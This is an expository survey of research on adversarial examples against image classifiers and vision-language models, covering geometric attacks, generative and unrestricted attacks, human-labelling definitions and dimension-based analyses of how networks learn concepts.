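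Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have the same weakness. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on multiple-choice questions. At least one of the shifts they tried changed its answer for 16.8% of images, and at least one rotation did so for 16.6%. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable. Some of the changed answers had been wrong to begin with, since the model's initial accuracy was only 61.7%. Counting only answers that were right at first, rotation made about 9% wrong and shifting about 4%.

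Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, compared many kinds of change across nine open models. Turning the picture upside down reduced average accuracy by 10.3 percentage points, and strong stretching or resampling reduced it by up to 34 points. Severe darkening, which is a large change in any lp distance, reduced it by only 1.6 points. An upside-down flip has no degrees of freedom, because each picture has exactly one flipped version. Some of the loss from flipping may be legitimate, since a flip can change the right answer to a question about which object is above another.

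These models are fairly small, and nobody seems to have run a comparable worst-case search on the largest commercial ones. The closest recent test is in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.2 was 96% to 99% accurate at telling whether a picture had been rotated, depending on the style of picture. But being able to recognise a rotation doesn't imply being able to ignore it, or vice versa.

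### Editing one attribute

Rotations and shifts don't change what is in the scene. To do that, an attacker can use a generator that takes attributes as input. *SemanticAdv* (2019) describes a method that starts from a real image and a chosen wrong label. The generator edits a single attribute of the image, and the attack searches for an edited version that the classifier gives that label. Because only one attribute is edited, the change is easier to describe than a pattern spread over all the pixels.

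*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applies a similar idea to a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as male or female. A deliberate search over attribute settings fooled the classifier more often than the worst of ten random settings in all but one case, and editing several attributes generally worked better than editing one. People need to check the edited pictures, because adding a beard or changing a hairstyle may change their answer too, even if the result looks realistic.

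Geometry also explains less when pictures depend on fewer attributes. If a single bell-shaped attribute determined the picture, and a classifier divided its range into ten equally common labels, half of the pictures would still be within 0.36 of another label by the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues. But two random pictures would be only about 1.1 apart, so a change of 0.36 would cover a third of the distance between them. With 100 attributes, it would cover less than 3%. An attack that succeeds by adjusting one or two attributes is therefore evidence about what the classifier has learned, provided that people confirm the original label still applies.

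## What is left when any change is allowed?

The rotations and edits above all start from a labelled picture, but an attacker may not need one. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) points out that someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign could manufacture a new sign with a different font or size, as long as people still recognise it. An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that people label clearly and the classifier labels wrongly. This definition involves only one image, so it requires no distance. Researchers have no nearby original to copy the label from, so they have to ask people what each image shows.

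### Which attackers need a starting image?

Gilmer and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, sort attacks by what the attacker may submit.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Starting image | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given image with changes that nobody can detect | Yes | None found |
| Content-preserving | A given image with any change that keeps its content | Yes | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
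| Non-suspicious | Anything that looks or sounds real to a person | No | An advert with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained | Anything that carries the required content | No | Spam |
| Unconstrained | Anything at all | No | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

An altered image has to stay within some distance of the starting image only if people must be unable to tell the two apart. People watching a pirated boxing match will accept a cropped video or a recording of a television screen, as long as they can still see the fight. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need indistinguishable changes and found no compelling case.

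They also tried two content-preserving attacks on a digit classifier that was then the most robust to l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only background pixels away from the digit's strokes. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle typically fooled the classifier within six attempts. An lp ball large enough to include the background changes would also contain images of other digits, so enlarging the ball would not solve the problem.

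Unrestricted adversarial examples belong with the content-constrained inputs. The image must clearly show a cat, for example, but it can be any cat.

### Nothing left to expand

The geometric argument expands a set of errors by epsilon, which requires a distance. One can still define a distance under the new rules by setting it to zero between two images if the attacker may replace one with the other, and to infinity otherwise. This distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so the general theorem applies, but it yields nothing useful.

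Suppose first that only content-preserving changes are allowed, and that no single content accounts for much of the probability. A set that contains every picture of half the contents does not grow when expanded, so the concentration function stays at about 1/2. As with classes that lie far apart, the theorem then guarantees nothing until the error rate reaches about 50%.

With content-constrained inputs, all clear pictures of cats are at distance zero from one another, so if the classifier mislabels one, the attacker can submit it in place of any other. This would be just as true if only three pictures of cats existed, so it doesn't depend on high dimension. Adversarial examples are then inevitable only if every classifier mislabels at least one clear image. Geometry can't establish that, because the human labelling is itself a classifier with no errors on these images.

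An unrestricted attack therefore succeeds because of the mistakes a particular model makes on inputs that people find clear. The crudest such attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. If a classifier mislabels one clear image in a million, an attacker who can try three million clear images has a 95% chance of finding a mistake. Many defences against lp attacks increase the error rate on unaltered images, which makes this attack easier.

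Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this in a separate passage. He thinks the number of errors usually matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find and reuse them, and whether many models share them. This is a fair point about security, but it concerns how people find errors and doesn't show that every classifier must have them.

### Images made from scratch

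Song and colleagues used a generator that takes a list of random numbers and a label, and produces an image to match. To make a 3 that a classifier misreads, they proceeded as follows:

1. Start with random numbers and ask the generator for a 3.
2. Adjust the numbers so that the classifier under attack becomes more confident in a wrong label.
3. At the same time, keep a second classifier, trained along with the generator, confident that the image is a 3.
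4. Show the result to five people, who each choose a digit or "N/A", and take the majority answer.

The search also penalises numbers that stray far from their starting values. This penalty is a kind of distance, but it is there to keep different searches from ending at the same picture. As a check on step 4, people labelled ordinary digits, and 99.6% of the majority answers were correct.

| Classifier under attack | Success of lp attacks | Success of unrestricted attacks |
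|---|---|---|
| Digits, first certified defence | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Digits, second certified defence | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers, adversarial training | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Celebrity faces (male or female), adversarial training | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The proofs for the certified defences remain correct because they cover only l-infinity changes of up to 0.1 to known digits.

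The two columns measure different things. In the tests on certified defences, the classifier had already misclassified every generated image, and the success rate is the share that people labelled as intended. A rate of 88.8% therefore means that the generator usually drew a recognisable digit, but the share of all recognisable digits that the classifier gets wrong could still be tiny.

Other networks made far fewer errors on the same images. Song and colleagues took the digits that fooled the adversarially trained network, kept those that people had confirmed, and showed them to five other classifiers. Three of these labelled 93% to 95% of the images correctly, and the two certified ones labelled 77% and 84% correctly, so most of the images were not inherently hard to classify. Without a distance, geometry gives no reason to expect any classifier to make errors, though a defender of the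 geometric reply could still say that each has its own.

Song and colleagues offer an explanation that involves dimension, applying the weighted-sum argument for lp attacks to the generator's input numbers instead of the pixels. This may well explain why the search is so easy, but it assumes that the network behaves almost linearly. If a classifier recognised every 3 the generator can draw, the search would fail however many input numbers the generator takes.

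People could often tell that the images were artificial. In the test on the first certified defence, people shown a generated digit and a real one picked out the generated one 77% of the time. For an lp attack strong enough to succeed about as often, the figure was 93%. The generated images still count as unrestricted examples, which only have to be clearly recognisable.

### Attacks with newer image generators

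Recent attacks use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) steers such a model with two prompts, for example "burger" and "banana and burger", and pushes it towards pictures that a chosen classifier labels as a banana. The attack uses no starting image, and it fooled the chosen classifier 97% to nearly 100% of the time. When the wrong label was chosen to be similar to the true one, images made to fool ResNet-50, a standard network, fooled nine networks 68% of the time on average, compared with 18% for AutoAttack's lp changes.

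Collins and colleagues think networks rely on cues that usually accompany an object, so a network that has learned to associate sharks with the ocean may fail on a shark lying on sand. They regard ordinary test errors as the strongest kind of unrestricted example, because nobody has altered the image. This is the argument from diverging concepts, made without reference to distance.

But a picture made from the prompt "banana and burger" may contain a banana, in which case the label "banana" isn't clearly wrong. Collins and colleagues also acknowledge that visual artifacts inflated the success rate of some of their attacks on the largest network. Human labels are needed to settle such cases. *SCOOTER* reviewed papers on unrestricted attacks and found that many either don't assess image quality or use automated scores that predict human perception poorly.

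Asking people what they see can change whether an attack counts as successful, because a machine has hardly been fooled if most people give the same answer it does. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), 121 people judged images meant to make a machine detect a stop sign where people don't see one. One earlier attack included the word "STOP" in the picture, and 68% of people identified the result as a stop sign.

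*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these human studies. It builds on *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the single starting image with a range of pictures of one subject in different poses and settings. Jiang and colleagues generated a picture of each of 20 subjects, such as a particular dog or teapot. They then added a second object, which they call the carrier, to the background and steered the generator until ResNet-50 assigned the picture one of 30 target labels.

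Three people looked at each of 5,400 images and chose its main subject from four labels: the true subject, the target and two others. The images included some that had failed to fool the network. The majority chose the true subject for all but two images.

In some pictures the carrier was an example of the target, such as a zebra behind the dog. People in the study were asked for the main subject, not whether "zebra" would be a wrong answer, so it is doubtful that these pictures count as adversarial examples. Pictures with some other object as the carrier are better evidence. Two of the three attack methods still fooled ResNet-50 on at least 95% of those, and the third on 30%. Other networks were mostly unaffected, with the target among their top five guesses for only 3% to 7% of the images, so these failures, too, seem to come largely from what one network had learned.

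### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with much stricter rules about labels. The classifier only has to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers may submit any picture of either, including their own photographs, 3D renderings and the output of image generators (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*).

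At least three people check each submission, and all of them must be certain that it meets the rules. The image must contain a bird or a bicycle, but not both. The object must fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and must be real or look real, which excludes toys and drawings.

The classifier may answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It loses if it labels even one valid image as the wrong object. Its code is public, so attackers can search for mistakes on their own computers before they submit anything. It must also correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures, so that it can't win by abstaining on everything. Half of the prize money was to go to the first defence that survived for 90 days.

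The organisers began with a warm-up of three fixed attacks: one within an l-infinity ball, one within an l2 ball, and a search over rotations and shifts. The contest's GitHub page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists scores that let a classifier skip a fifth of the images. An ordinary network scored 2.5%, 8% and 49.5%. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% on all three. According to the page, the organisers were checking this result and preparing to launch the full contest, but they seem never to have launched it. The code last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's directory entry, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*.

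Nobody therefore knows whether a classifier could have survived the 90 days. The perfect warm-up score is weak evidence, because Brown and colleagues had already defeated both ball attacks by adding random noise to the input and rounding the network's output to 0 or 1. This hid the information the attacks needed without removing the network's mistakes.

### Declining to answer

Even where a distance is available, Shafahi and colleagues list answering "don't know" among the ways a classifier can escape the inevitability theorems. If a theorem guarantees that a picture has a neighbour with a different label, and that label is "don't know", the classifier has made no mistake. Error-region theorems start from a set of existing errors and expand it, but a classifier that answers "don't know" to a fifth of clear pictures may still have made no errors.

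Abstaining also makes the classifier's task easier. With only two answers, the border between "bird" and "bicycle" has to run entirely through pictures that people find unclear. If the classifier can abstain, it can answer "bird" only for pictures well inside the set that people call birds, so it doesn't have to learn exactly where that set ends.

Doing this requires the classifier to detect when it might be wrong. Low confidence does not reliably identify errors, because networks are often highly confident in blatant mistakes. The search that Song and colleagues used is also designed to raise confidence in the wrong label.

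Letting a classifier abstain means that some clear pictures get no answer. Under the contest's rules, these can include up to a fifth of the ordinary ones and every picture an attacker submits, so a classifier that rejected anything slightly unusual could win the prize but be of little use elsewhere. How much this matters depends on what happens after the classifier abstains. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a home assistant that is unsure who should receive a private message can ask its owner. A self-driving car that can't tell whether a person is ahead has nobody to ask, and if it stops whenever it is unsure, an attacker can block a road with a confusing picture.

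## Is the claim circular once the distance is human similarity?

The bird-or-bicycle contest needed no distance because its attackers could submit any clear picture. Another option is to keep the idea of a small change but let people judge which changes are small. Step 2 of the geometric reply, the claim that nearby inputs are the same to a human, would then be true by definition. But who counts as robust may then also be a matter of definition.

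### The charge

Suppose a change counts as small if people give the image the same label before and after it, and a classifier is wrong whenever its label differs from theirs. The human labelling is also a classifier, and under these definitions it is never wrong and no small change alters its label. It therefore has no adversarial examples, so the claim that every classifier has them is false.

If human judgment is the standard, humans are perfectly robust by definition. A list of labels chosen at random would be perfectly robust too if we adopted it as the standard. This circularity also undermines the argument that human vision proves robustness is possible, because human robustness would not be evidence about the brain.

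Elsayed and colleagues, who raised this problem of definition, reply that a mistake need not be defined as a departure from the human answer. Whether a number is prime, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and people in a hurry are probably bad at judging it. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) also judges mistakes by "some absolute standard of correct behavior". Human labellers may be the best approximation to that standard, but they fall for optical illusions, and Goodfellow hopes for machines that are harder to fool than people. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) mentions "the dress", a photograph whose colours people see differently, though the real dress had particular colours and some of those people were therefore wrong.

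The reply works for photographs of real things, because the object in front of the camera determines the true class. It works less well for altered images. Elsayed and colleagues concede that an altered image probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, which makes its true class philosophically hard to define. They use the label that people gave the unaltered image and assume that the change is too small to alter the true class, so they still rely on the proximity assumption.

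With that assumption, people could in principle have adversarial examples, such as an altered photograph of a cat that everyone calls a dog. But if everyone still calls it a dog after looking for as long as they like, it is hard to insist that the picture shows a cat. For altered images, people's considered judgment therefore tends to become the standard again, which reopens the charge of circularity.

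Some researchers nevertheless treat human robustness as an open factual question. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes a "crocodile conjecture", that people have no adversarial examples. It says the answer is strictly unknown but calls such examples exceedingly unlikely, and it does not count images that are merely hard to recognise. The question is open only if something other than people's considered labels determines when people are wrong.

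Whether the claim is circular therefore depends on how human similarity is defined. Two images could count as similar if people give them the same label, if they look identical to people, or if they are close under a separately chosen distance and have the same true label.

### When "similar" means "gets the same label"

The claim is circular here. As with unrestricted attacks, a single misclassified picture of a cat counts as an adversarial example for every clear picture of a cat. Saying that adversarial examples are inevitable then means only that no classifier is perfect, which is probably true of every network anyone will train but has nothing to do with geometry.

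This kind of similarity also makes vulnerability depend on how finely people sort images. Suppose a classifier makes 20 mistakes, scattered at random, on 100,000 images, and each would count as a mistake under any set of labels, such as calling a terrier a truck. If people sort the images into ten equal classes, about 88% of images belong to a class that contains a mistake. If they sort them into a thousand equal classes, only about 2% do, even though the classifier and the images are the same.

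Human similarity also cannot serve as an independent test, because Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. They remark that the broadest definition of an adversarial example, any input on which the classifier and the human labelling disagree, has been difficult to work with because it relies on that labelling. Researchers therefore used small perturbations instead.

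### When "similar" means "cannot be told apart"

To find out whether people can tell two images apart, an experimenter shows them both images and asks whether they are the same. People don't have to label the images, so using this kind of similarity as the distance doesn't make the claim circular.

Imperceptibility is a matter of degree. Gilmer and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, note that it depends on how long people look and whether they are motivated to find a difference. It also depends on how many answers the experimenter collects. Veerabadran and colleagues found a tiny effect for changes of two brightness steps, but it shows up only in a pool of a great many answers.

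A bigger complication is that this similarity isn't transitive. People may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and still see at once that A differs from C. Brightening a black square by one of the 255 brightness steps is invisible, but after 255 such changes the square is white. This is enough to show that the human labelling is not robust by definition after all:

1. Take any rule that gives every image exactly one label and uses at least two labels. Pick one image that it labels "cat" and another that it labels "truck".
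2. Turn the first image into the second by moving every pixel value towards its target by at most one brightness step at a time. This takes no more than 255 changes, each of a size that Redgrave and Czajka's participants almost always missed. (If that still seems too visible, change a single colour value by one step at a time. For a CIFAR-10 image, this takes at most 783,360 changes.)
3. Find the first image in the chain that the rule doesn't label "cat". The image just before it is labelled "cat", and people can't tell the two apart.

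The argument requires only that the image space be connected, meaning that a series of invisible changes can turn any image into any other. It applies to every network and to the human labelling. Dai and Gifford similarly observe that, for lp changes, any class smaller than the whole image space must contain some images that are not robust.

The two images can get different labels and still be indistinguishable, because people don't label images reliably in the middle of the chain. Suppose the share of people who answer "cat" falls evenly from 100% to zero over the 255 changes. Each change then lowers the share by about 0.4 percentage points, and detecting such a small difference near the halfway mark would take roughly 250,000 answers per image. A majority vote still has to switch at some point, and so does the person in Dai and Gifford's room, whose first answer to each image is final.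 But where the switch falls is more or less arbitrary.

It is also unclear which image of the pair is the adversarial example. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the question, for the usual definition, of whether the original input should count as adversarial relative to its neighbour. If the rule is the human labelling itself, neither label is wrong, so people have adversarial examples under the prediction-change definition but not under the error-region definition.

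The chain argument guarantees a switch somewhere along each chain, but not where it falls. If the chain runs from a photograph of a cat to a photograph of a truck, the images in the middle are blends of the two, which no camera would produce. A classifier that switches from "cat" to "truck" at the 128th image has its vulnerable pair there, more than a hundred changes away from either photograph. If every such chain switches among the blends, no natural photograph is vulnerable to an invisible change, as with classes separated by a wide gap, but if the switches come right next to the photographs, all of them are vulnerable. The proof applies in both cases, so it doesn't show how many natural images are near a switch.

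The argument also doesn't explain sudden changes of confidence. A classifier could become slightly less sure of "cat" at each step of the chain, as a crowd of people would. It doesn't have to jump from one confident answer to another within a single invisible step. When a network does that on a clear photograph, the cause must be something other than the fact that labels have to change somewhere along the chain.

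### When the distance is separate and the true label must stay the same

A definition can also combine a measured distance with a separate requirement that the true label stay the same. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) uses such a definition. In a toy problem, this rules out an altered point that seemed to defeat every classifier, because its true label differs from the original point's.

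Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, work out the consequences exactly for a simple classifier. Each input is a list of d numbers. The true rule multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the score is positive. The model works the same way but has its own weights. An attack is "consistent" if it flips the model's answer without changing the true score.

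The model's list of weights is a vector, which one can split into a part that points along the true weights and a part at right angles to them. A change that leaves the true score alone can affect the model only through the right-angled part. For l2 changes of length up to ε, a consistent attack therefore exists exactly when

ε × (length of the right-angled part) ≥ |the model's score for the input|

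If the attacker may also change the true score, the length of the model's whole weight vector replaces the length of the part at right angles to the true weights. That part is √(1 − m²) times as long as the whole vector, where m is the correlation between the model's weights and the true ones. Forbidding changes to the true score is therefore equivalent to multiplying the attacker's ε by √(1 − m²), which is about one-seventh when m is 0.99.

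Keeping the true score is a stricter condition than keeping the true label, since a score can fall from 5 to 3 and still be positive. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that their figures are therefore lower limits on how often a label-preserving attack exists. In this simple setting, the label-preserving figure can also be calculated directly. The table gives this figure for inputs of 3,072 values drawn independently from a bell curve, scaled to a typical length of 1, and changes of length up to 0.05. The last three columns show the share of inputs for which some change flips the model's answer.

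| Correlation with the true rule | Mistakes on unaltered inputs | Any change | True label kept | True score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 99% | 99% | 30% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 99% | 99% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

If a change counts as adversarial even when it alters the true label, what the model has learned makes no difference, and the geometric reply relies on this result. But if the true label has to stay the same, a classifier with exactly the right concept has no adversarial examples, as in the north-and-south example. The reply's central claim, that such a classifier would still have them, is then false.

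The "true label kept" column still partly supports the reply, because a model that is wrong on 1.4% of inputs is about as vulnerable as one that is wrong on a third of them. The model's border and the true border cross at the centre of the data, and the model is wrong in the wedge between them. However thin the wedge is, nearly every input lies within 0.05 of its edge. For linear models of this kind, adversarial examples are evidence that the model's rule isn't exactly right, but they are almost no guide to how wrong it is.

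The "true score kept" column distinguishes better models from worse ones, but less so as the number of dimensions grows. With 150,528 values instead of 3,072, the figure for a correlation of 0.999 rises from 10% to about 61%. Vilucchio and colleagues show that, for a fixed ε, the figure approaches 100% as dimensions increase unless the model matches the true rule perfectly.

Whether a model can match it perfectly depends on which values the true weights can take. In their main setting, the weights can take any value, and no finite amount of data determines them exactly. Even the best possible estimate's error rate shrinks only in proportion to the number of dimensions per training example and never reaches zero, so they call consistent attacks "irreducible" under their assumptions. If the true weights come from a short list of possible values, or most of them are zero, enough data can recover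 them exactly. In their calculations for trained models, more data also reduced the error under consistent attacks faster than the error under unrestricted ones.

This is a real inevitability result, and it isn't circular, because neither the distance nor the true rule depends on the model under attack. But it covers only models that learn from limited data, and it assumes linear rules and Gaussian inputs. If photographs of cats and trucks lie apart, there may be hardly any photographs near where the two borders cross.

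For photographs, the true rule would have to be something like the human labelling, which then has no errors by definition. The charge of circularity is therefore partly right, because the claim has to be narrowed from every classifier to every classifier that makes mistakes. The remaining question is how many images are close enough to each mistake to be at risk.

### How much damage do the mistakes do?

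The answer depends on how a classifier's mistakes are distributed. In a simplified example, a class consists of 1,000 equally large groups of images. People can't tell apart the images within a group, but they can tell one group from another. (Real images don't divide so neatly, as the chain argument shows.) A classifier mislabels 1% of the class. An image is vulnerable if the classifier mislabels it or another image in its group.

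| Where the mistakes are | Vulnerable images |
|---|---|
| Every image in 10 groups | 1% |
| Half of the images in 20 groups | 2% |
| A tenth of the images in 100 groups | 10% |
| A hundredth of the images in all 1,000 groups | 100% |

Every row has the same error rate, number of dimensions and people. The rows differ only in whether the classifier treats images alike when people can't tell them apart. In the top row it always does, so an attacker who makes invisible changes can't cause any errors beyond the classifier's ordinary ones. In the bottom row, every image looks identical to one that the classifier gets wrong.

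A defender of inevitability might answer that we should expect the result in the bottom row. If mistakes fell independently at random, a group of only 1,000 images would contain at least one mistake with a probability of 99.996%. Real groups would be vastly larger, since a typical CIFAR-10 photograph has more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ variants within one brightness step per value. Almost every image will therefore be vulnerable unless the mistakes are clustered together.

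But a classifier can keep them together without becoming more accurate. We can build a new classifier by choosing one image at random from each group and giving the whole group the label that the classifier in the bottom row gives that image. Each chosen image has a 1% chance of being one of the mistakes, so on average the new classifier mislabels 10 entire groups. Its expected error rate is still 1%, but the expected share of vulnerable images falls from 100% to 1%.

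Building this classifier requires knowing which images people can't tell apart. In a connected image space, it would also need a border somewhere, and some images next to that border would remain vulnerable. Still, the example shows that an error rate alone doesn't determine how many images are vulnerable to invisible changes. That also depends on where the classifier's mistakes fall relative to the differences people ignore. Concentration of measure would limit how much the number could vary if photographs concentrated at distances people can't see, but the estimates for CIFAR-10 suggest that they don't, at least under lp. The geometric reply was meant to avoid the question of where the mistakes fall by showing that adversarial examples would appear whatever the classifier had learned.

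### The defence of the theorems

A mathematician can fairly say that the theorems are not at fault here. Shafahi and colleagues define adversarial examples without mentioning people, so their proof is not circular. They also write that "the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed one", because the limit on robustness depends on the data and the attacker's strength as well as the distance.

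Other researchers also acknowledge using distance as a substitute. Dai and Gifford note that imperceptibility is hard to define formally, so the size of a change often stands in for it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper that popularised the lp ball used it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems.

The defence is sound, although the theorists somewhat encouraged readers to draw broader conclusions. Shafahi and colleagues introduce adversarial examples as small and often imperceptible changes, and they end by suggesting that the limits for complex images may be "far worse than our intuition tells us", which may well be right for some distances.

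However, accepting the defence creates a difficulty for the geometric reply. If the distance is fixed in advance, some of the changes the theorems guarantee alter how people label a picture. If people's own labels determine which changes count as small, the human labelling is exempt from the theorems' conclusion. An argument that even a perfect copy of the human concept would have adversarial examples needs a single meaning of "small" that avoids both problems.

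## What has been found by measuring human and machine invariances directly?

Both meanings of "small" compare an altered image with its original, but researchers can also compare whole sets of images. An observer's invariance class is the set of inputs it treats as the same thing, such as every image a person would call a cat. If a network had the human concept of a cat, its class would contain the same images as ours, however far apart those images are.

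### Cats made from static

Salvatore and colleagues, whose estimate of about 3,060 directions appeared in the argument from diverging concepts, study a network's "perceptual manifold". For CIFAR-10, this is the set of all images to which the network gives a label with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and repeatedly making whichever small change most increases the network's confidence.

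They collected up to a million images in this way and estimated the dimension of the resulting set by two methods. One of these, the participation ratio, equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ is the variance of the images along each principal component. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

The second method estimates dimension from the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours in the sample. In a d-dimensional set, the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first with probability μ⁻ᵈ. On a line, it is more than twice as far away half of the time, but in ten dimensions this happens about one time in a thousand. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the sample is enormous, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower limits.

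| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, network's class | Participation ratio, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

The second method gives about 24 for the CIFAR-10 photographs and about 150 for the most robust networks. CLIP, which matches images with captions, had a participation ratio similar to ResNet-50's. Its samples for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a caption of random letters both looked like noise.

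Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher accuracy under l-infinity attacks was associated with a lower participation ratio. People could recognise a few samples from the most robust networks. In one network, the recognisable samples were those for the horse, dog and deer classes, which had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

### From dimension to distance

To explain why a high-dimensional class would lead to adversarial examples, Salvatore and colleagues model the class as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The average squared l2 distance from an image of static to the ellipsoid is then about

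(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the gap that remains in the ellipsoid's own directions, where R is its typical radius. For 3,072 values, the formula gives these distances:

| Dimensions of the class | Typical radius | Distance from static |
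|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 22.6 |
| 3,060 | 1 | 21.6 |
| 3,060 | 22.6 | 1.4 |

Raising the dimension from 10 to 3,060 makes little difference if the radius stays at 1. The class comes close to most images only if it is also wide, so dimension alone doesn't explain adversarial examples even in this model.

As expected, the search changed the static very little for the classes with the highest dimension, and by a distance of about 24 (a squared distance of about 600) for those with the lowest. When Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs instead, the distances to the "truck" class were slightly shorter but varied between networks in much the same way.

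### Geometry on the other side of the dispute

The geometric reply treats high dimension as a property of the space of images, which all classifiers share. Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimension, but they mean the dimension of the network's class. They point out that training can reduce this dimension but can't change the number of values in an image. All 18 of their networks receive 3,072 values, yet accuracy under attack ranges from zero to more than 70%, so the number of values can't account for the difference.

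The geometry then becomes an argument that the human and network concepts differ. If the human class for "cat" had only 10 or 20 dimensions, it would leave most of the space empty, and the network's class would come close to every point in the space because the network had learned to accept far too many inputs as cats.

Salvatore and colleagues also address the theory that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but people can't see. They reply that robust networks compress the whole class, which involves more than ignoring particular patterns.

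### How much of the gap comes from the sampling?

Some of the link between high dimension and short distance, probably a good deal of it, is built into the method. If a search moves static only a short way, the results stay almost as spread out as the static. A million images of pure static, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 for images of 3,072 values and about 131,000 for images of 150,528 values, which is very close to the figures for the standard networks. The true dimension of the static is slightly higher in both cases, but a finite sample lowers the estimate.

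The starting point matters for the same reason. If the search started from single-colour images, which differ only in their amounts of red, green and blue, the results could form a set of at most three dimensions, whatever the network had learned.

The experiment does establish that a small change can turn static into a confident "cat". This is close to what the inevitability theorems predict, because static fills the cube evenly. The inequality behind the cube theorem implies that if a class fills only a millionth of the cube, half of all static images lie within an l2 distance of 1.9 of it. The theorem gives no similar guarantee for photographs, so the short distances measured from photographs are better evidence about what the networks have learned.

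Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, had started from a training photograph of another class instead of from static. They picked a few random directions and searched for a combination of them that would move the photograph into the target class. A line and a plane in ordinary space generally meet because their dimensions add up to three. By the same reasoning, if k random directions are just enough to reach the class in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, the class has a dimension of about 3,072 − k. For every CIFAR-10 class, fewer than 72 directions were enough to reach 50% confidence, which puts the dimension above 3,000.

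This confirms that the classes of standard networks are high-dimensional, but it doesn't show that they are alien. The method measures how wide a range of directions leads to a class, regardless of how far away the class is. By this measure, the region on one side of a flat cut has almost all 3,072 dimensions, and the "north" class in the north-and-south example would too, even for the classifier that applies the true rule.

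Fort and colleagues also found the opposite trend. Networks with higher-dimensional classes coped better with random noise and with 15 common kinds of image corruption. Larger training sets and wider networks raised the dimension, while training on randomly shuffled labels lowered it. A network trained on shuffled labels has learned nothing general about cats, so a lower dimension can't simply mean a more human concept. The two trends are compatible, since the 2026 study looked at deliberate attacks and included many networks trained to resist them. (Combining several networks raised accuracy and lowered the dimension, an exception to the 2022 pattern.)

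The two estimates used in 2026 don't always agree either. For the "dog" class of a network with 43% accuracy under attack, the participation ratio was 1,397 and the neighbour method gave at least 295. For a more robust network, with 71% accuracy, the participation ratio was lower, at 133, but the neighbour estimate was higher, at 2,138.

### The human side of the comparison

The figure of 10 to 20 dimensions comes from photographs alone. If invisible noise is added to a photograph of a cat, people still see a cat, whichever way the noise changes the pixels. Strictly speaking, the set of images that people classify as cats therefore has all 3,072 dimensions.

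Invisible noise would leave the participation ratio at about 10, because that measure gives little weight to directions in which the images hardly vary, but the neighbour method is more sensitive to it. If the sample included a hundred noisy versions of every photograph, each image's nearest neighbours would be other versions of the same photograph, and the neighbour method's estimate would rise from about 24 to a few hundred.

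Larger changes can also raise the participation ratio. For example, a 32-by-32 photograph of a cat could sit in the middle of a 224-by-224 frame, with static filling the rest. People can usually recognise CIFAR-10 photographs, which are that size, so they should still find the cat. If the photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and their values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the ratio for the framed pictures is about 33,000. This is about a quarter of ResNet-50's figure, whereas the photographs' own figure of 20 is several thousand times smaller than ResNet-50's.

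The framed cats are not typical of the images people recognize as cats, nor is static that a search has altered until a network labels it "cat" typical of the images the network labels that way. A fair comparison would choose both samples by the same rule.

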